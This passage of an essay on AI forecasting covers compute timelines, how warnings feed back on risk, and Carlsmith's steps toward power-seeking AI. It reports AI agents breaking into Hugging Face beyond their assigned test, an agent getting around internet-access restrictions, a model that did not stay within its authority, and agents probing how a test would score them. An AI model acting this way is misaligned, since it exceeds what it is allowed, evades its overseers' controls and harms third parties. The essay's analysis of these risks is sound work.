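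Different estimates of such inputs can move a forecast by decades. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a biologically inspired model to estimate when companies will be able to afford enough computation for AI that transforms the economy. In 2020 the model gave a median of 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* keeps her 2020 estimate of the computation required but uses the tournament superforecasters' figures for other inputs, which moves the median to about 2090.

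More money eases several limits on AI only slowly or not at all. A company may wait years for the power stations and grid connections it orders, and new chip factories also take years to build. Data is harder to buy, because people have written only so much. Companies can pay experts to write more and let models practise on problems the models generate themselves, but this works best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the main findings of a panel that reviews AI every five years for Stanford University. The panel thinks that adding more data and computation is running into limits on both, and that developers are turning to systems that compute for longer when answering a question.

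Better algorithms are the hardest of these to forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects current methods to suffice with small improvements, which implies AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and another that thinks deep learning will hit fundamental limits, which implies AGI in the 2050s or later. Whether current methods can reach AGI does not depend on what either camp believes, just as the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits did not depend on what Szilard believed. But belief in AI attracts funding for thousands of researchers who look for alternatives, which can make a breakthrough more likely without guaranteeing one.

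Feedback also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Sarma and his colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more reliable signals of AI progress, because investors risk their own money. Suppose that ten analysts predict AGI soon, an investor believes them and spends $10 billion, and an eleventh analyst then brings his forecast forward because of that spending. He is right to expect faster progress, since the money buys chips. But the investment gives him no new evidence that the method works, because the investor was relying on the ten analysts. Sarma's team recognises that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. This weakens the team's argument that the move towards earlier dates is a strong signal because several independent methods agree.

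### Warnings that change the danger

Warnings of catastrophe are harder to check than forecasts of capability. Every recorded prediction that the world would end has failed, but that would be true however great the danger had been, because nobody would have survived human extinction to record a correct prediction. Survivors could record a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but the years without one so far are little evidence about that risk either. In the 2022 tournament the median expert put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.35 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.01 percent, so both expected none. If 2030 arrives without such a catastrophe, the odds will shift in the superforecasters' favour by only about a third of one percent.

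People also react to warnings. In 2026 AI companies and governments took precautions that would have seemed unlikely a few years earlier. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. On June 12 the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count as such a block, because Anthropic had already released the models.

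In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its own rules, and it stopped internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent, a program that acts on its own, got around restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal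 safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

Most of these pauses followed incidents and test results. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Forecasts alone had not stopped OpenAI from running that test. But OpenAI had defined its danger levels in 2023, before any of its models came near the top level, because its staff expected that a model might. That forecast helped determine what the company would do when the evidence arrived. Judging whether the pauses prevented anything is as hard as judging whether the year 2000 repairs did.

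Warnings can also increase the danger. Rivals who hear that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill people on a vast scale also learn that it will soon be powerful. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped bring about the American one, and an AI company that fears a reckless competitor may hurry to stay ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If every company follows such a rule, none will pause when the race is close, which is when they hurry most.

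Grunberg and Modigliani's method for the wheat forecast also works here. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the risk by 0.5 points and to racing that raises it by 0.2. A forecast of 10 percent then reduces the risk to 7 percent, so the forecast is too high. A forecast that allows for its own effect satisfies *P* = 10 − 0.3*P*, which gives about 7.7 percent. If precautions instead lower the risk by 0.2 points and racing raises it by 0.5, the equation becomes *P* = 10 + 0.3*P*, which gives about 14.3 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, or even whether the net effect raises or lowers the risk, so knowing that feedback exists is not enough to decide whether to adjust a published risk upwards or downwards.

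Forecasters already try to allow for some of the reaction to warnings. In the 2026 survey, some expected smaller disasters to force governments to impose safeguards before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others stressed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. In the 2022 tournament, some participants expected regulation to work, while others thought nobody would pay enough for protection that everyone would share. So if no catastrophe happens, those who forecast a high risk can't simply blame the reaction to warnings for their error, because their forecasts were supposed to include that reaction.

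### Does the lesson from finance carry over?

One argument that the financial lesson still applies is that AI, like markets, depends on people's decisions. A forecast that AI will do most office work by 2035 is partly a forecast of what companies, lenders and governments will do.

People do react to AI forecasts, but that does not make the forecasts likely to fail. In AI, as with computer chips, investors who believe a forecast fund the work needed to meet it, so their reaction makes it more likely to come true until money, electricity or ideas run out. Lenders may also withdraw, as they do when credit booms end, and delay the technology. Forecasters should therefore give wider ranges of dates, but the risk of delay is no reason to think that AI will stop improving.

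Overconfidence is a better reason to doubt AI forecasts, because it can occur without a market. People who work on AI today have careers, shares and reputations that depend on it, and some of them probably give dates that are too early, as Simon did.

However, correcting for overconfidence by shifting every forecast from the 2022 tournament towards slower progress would have made the forecasts of the four AI results even less accurate. Such a correction makes more sense for claims about society than for claims about test scores. A forecast of catastrophe is partly a claim about society, because catastrophe depends on what people let AI systems do as well as on the systems themselves.

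People who reject the comparison with finance can point out that anyone can test an AI system. An investor in 1999 could not measure what an internet company would earn in ten years, but a sceptic today can give a model a new mathematics problem and see whether it solves it, and trading cannot change the result.

That reply is good on present abilities but weaker on catastrophe, for which nobody has an equivalent of Szilard's afternoon experiment. The break-in at Hugging Face does show that agents will sometimes attack targets outside their assigned test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. That behavior is a long way from a system that kills a tenth of humanity, and people disagree about how far.

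Breaking the claim into steps helps to locate the disagreement. Hadshar quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Carlsmith's estimates concern AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand their own situation.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | How belief could affect it |
|---|---|---|
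| People can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | Investment speeds it up if the methods work |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Hope of profit and fear of rivals strengthen them |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them unsafe but attractive | 40% | Warnings can pay for safety research, but some of the difficulty may be fixed |
| Some of the systems people use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Precautions make it less likely, and racing makes it more likely |

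Multiplying the four estimates gives about 14 percent. If every estimate were 10 percentage points too high, the result would be about 6 percent, and if every one were 10 points too low, about 25 percent. Modest errors in the same direction at every step therefore change the result greatly, which is the strongest reason to take the history of overconfidence seriously. But recent forecasts have underestimated AI's abilities, unlike those of 1958, which overestimated them, and abilities matter most to the first step. For the third step, the relevant evidence is how well researchers can control existing systems, and the 2026 pauses show that OpenAI was not satisfied with how well it could control its own.
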